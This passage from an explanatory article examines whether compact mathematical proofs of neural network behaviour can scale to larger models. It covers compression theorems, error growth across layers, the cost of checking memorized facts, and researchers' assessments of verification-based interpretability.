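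An earlier theorem, in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025), uses the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose a layer's output is a sum over its neurons of some cubic polynomial in each neuron's weight. Then the output depends only on the number of neurons and on the sums of the weights, their squares and their cubes, so a few numbers can replace a million weights. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach works for networks with one hidden layer between a narrow input and a narrow output, but can't compress a layer next to another wide layer, which is where most layers in large models are.

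In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) prove that a network of any depth can lose a fixed share of its weights with an error that falls as the network gets wider, which supports the hope about redundancy. They make no assumptions about the data. Their algorithm replaces one weight at a time with a random value whose average equals the original weight, so the largest effects of these changes cancel on average. At each step, it picks the weight whose replacement changes the loss least.

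But they control the average error, and they consider it too restrictive to require a small error on every input. According to them, the closest earlier analysis did require this, and the share of weights it could remove shrinks toward zero as networks grow.

### Would a smaller equivalent network shorten a proof?

Suppose a small network's scores are always within ε of the original's. A checker can run the small network instead, and wherever the right answer's score beats every other score by more than 2ε, the original network must also be right. With 304 times fewer weights, running every input takes about 304 times fewer operations, but the checker still has to run every input. The proofs for Max-of-K save computation mainly by covering many inputs with one check, which a smaller network doesn't do by itself.

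The checker also has to confirm ε without running the original network on every input. With Wang and colleagues' method, it would do this once by comparing the terms for the two networks, and the amount of computation wouldn't depend on the number of inputs. But they say that computing the higher-order terms takes a lot of time and memory, and they regard their construction as a proof that small networks exist.

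Their method is also most effective for networks with few inputs, where a checker needs it least. With two input numbers, a grid of a million points already covers the region finely. With ten, an equally fine grid would need 10³⁰ points, and 3,003 neurons per layer could be a real improvement if the error is small enough. The method might be worth trying in that middle range, but language models are far outside it.

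An average error can also be enough for a claim about average accuracy. Suppose the small network gives the right answer by a margin of more than 1 on 95% of inputs, and the margins of the two networks differ by 0.02 on average. The difference can exceed 1 on at most 2% of inputs, so the original network is right on at least 93%. The 0.02 is hard to establish. El Cheairi and colleagues bound the average difference over all the random choices their algorithm could make, which proves that some good small network exists. Checking how good a particular one is would normally require running both networks on the inputs.

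Some wide networks may have nothing for a proof to group. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) studies networks whose activation functions have an average output of zero. With random weights, such networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs, so knowing one output barely helps predict another. Dunbar suggests them as a test case for ARC's conjecture because they behave so much like random functions. Training presumably adds the shared structure that proofs depend on, but width alone can't provide it.

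### Deeper networks

The proofs for Max-of-K tabulate each route to the output, and a network with one attention head has only two. A layer in a larger model has several heads, each with its own attention weights, and the signal can go through any one of them or skip them all. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes, even without counting the MLP layers. It has only 124 million parameters. The attention weights in later layers also depend on what the earlier layers did, which adds further combinations.

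A checker can avoid listing the routes by carrying a limit on the error from layer to layer, as the crosscoder proof does. But each layer's stretch then multiplies the errors from earlier layers. The table shows the final limit if each layer adds an error of 0.01.

| Stretch per layer | 4 layers | 12 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 2.6 | 13 million |

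Wang and colleagues' method can offset this growth by using more powers. Each additional power shrinks a layer's error by a constant factor, so the number of powers only has to grow in proportion to depth, even though the error grows exponentially. For example, 50 layers that each stretch differences by 1.5 inflate an early error by about 600 million. If each power halves the error, 30 more powers offset this. With two input numbers, going from 10 powers to 40 raises the limit from 66 neurons per layer to 861, which is manageable. With ten input numbers, it raises the limit from about 185,000 to 10 billion.

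Neither the Max-of-K proofs nor the crosscoder bounds have a comparable way to reduce the error in each layer. A crosscoder with more features reconstructs the network more accurately, but nobody has shown that its error falls by a constant factor for each fixed increase in computation. If an explanation of attention and MLP layers had that property, depth would be a much smaller problem.

In real models, the difference between a layer and its interpretable stand-in also grows with depth. Ladner and Althoff compared every layer of GPT-2 with its stand-in. Both the limit they certified on the difference and the largest difference they found by searching rose in later layers, so looseness in the verification method can't explain the trend. They conclude that the stand-ins for later layers are arguably too inaccurate to support meaningful interpretations.

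They also had to check each layer separately, because current verification programs can't carry a region of inputs through the whole model. The results of the crosscoder experiments on Pythia changed little with model size, but none of those measurements is a bound on a complete model.

### More facts to check

Larger language models also memorize more facts. When a model follows a general rule, such as attending to the largest number, a proof can cover many inputs with one check, but an isolated fact usually needs its own case. The effect on the saving depends on how much computation it takes to check one fact.

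Suppose a model with P weights stores one fact for every 1,000 weights and was trained on 20 tokens per weight. If confirming each fact takes the equivalent of a full forward pass, or about P operations, checking the proof takes P²/1,000 operations. Running the training text takes 20 × P². Checking the proof therefore takes 20,000 times fewer operations, and this ratio stays the same as models grow.

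If the checker can instead confirm each fact by reading only the weights that store it, checking every fact takes about one pass through the weights, and the saving grows in proportion to P. The lookup-table network with one neuron per input can be checked this way, but in a trained model the checker also has to rule out interference between facts. If ruling this out took a forward pass for every pair of facts, the proof would grow with P³ and eventually become longer than brute force.

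Which of these is closest to the truth depends on how networks store facts, which is an empirical question. Gross told Filan that he expects proofs to get shorter only because networks generalize and so don't treat every input specially, but memorized facts don't generalize.

### What researchers expect

Gross and colleagues wrote in 2024 that whether their approach can scale to larger models is an open question. They thought the answer depends largely on whether researchers can get detailed and faithful explanations of large networks at all. The Max-of-4 bound dropped when the checker had less computation, which suggests that understanding isn't the only obstacle.

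Two recent assessments of interpretability are discouraging, if they are right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, says that most detailed analyses of how networks work cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgment than on mathematical principles. The same paper is optimistic that a mathematical theory of training could help by stating the field's assumptions precisely and explaining how mechanisms develop.

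*Interactions between crosscoder features*, also from 2026, identifies writing compact proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. But its automated method gives a non-vacuous bound for only one MLP layer, which suggests that loose bounds would be the next obstacle.

In early 2025, Gross told Filan that, in theory, he hadn't yet hit anything that looked like "a fundamental total obstacle to scaling proofs up". But he didn't expect compact proofs about the models companies deploy unless the companies train them to be easier to interpret. The only exception he allowed was a proof that runs the model on nearly every input and merges a few almost identical cases. These views are compatible because the first is about what is possible if people are willing to change the network. Gross thought developers might do that where the stakes are very high and they accept a large cost.

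Ladner and Althoff tried such training on an interpretable stand-in for the sixth layer of GPT-2, leaving GPT-2 itself unchanged. Retraining the stand-in to be easier to verify lowered the certified limit on its error by about 90%. It also made the stand-in simpler, with about 14 features active at a time, 81% fewer than before. But of the 20 strongest features on a given sentence, they could prove for only two or three that rewording the sentence would leave them among the strongest. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which is sensitive to rewording, so retraining the stand-in alone can't fix it.
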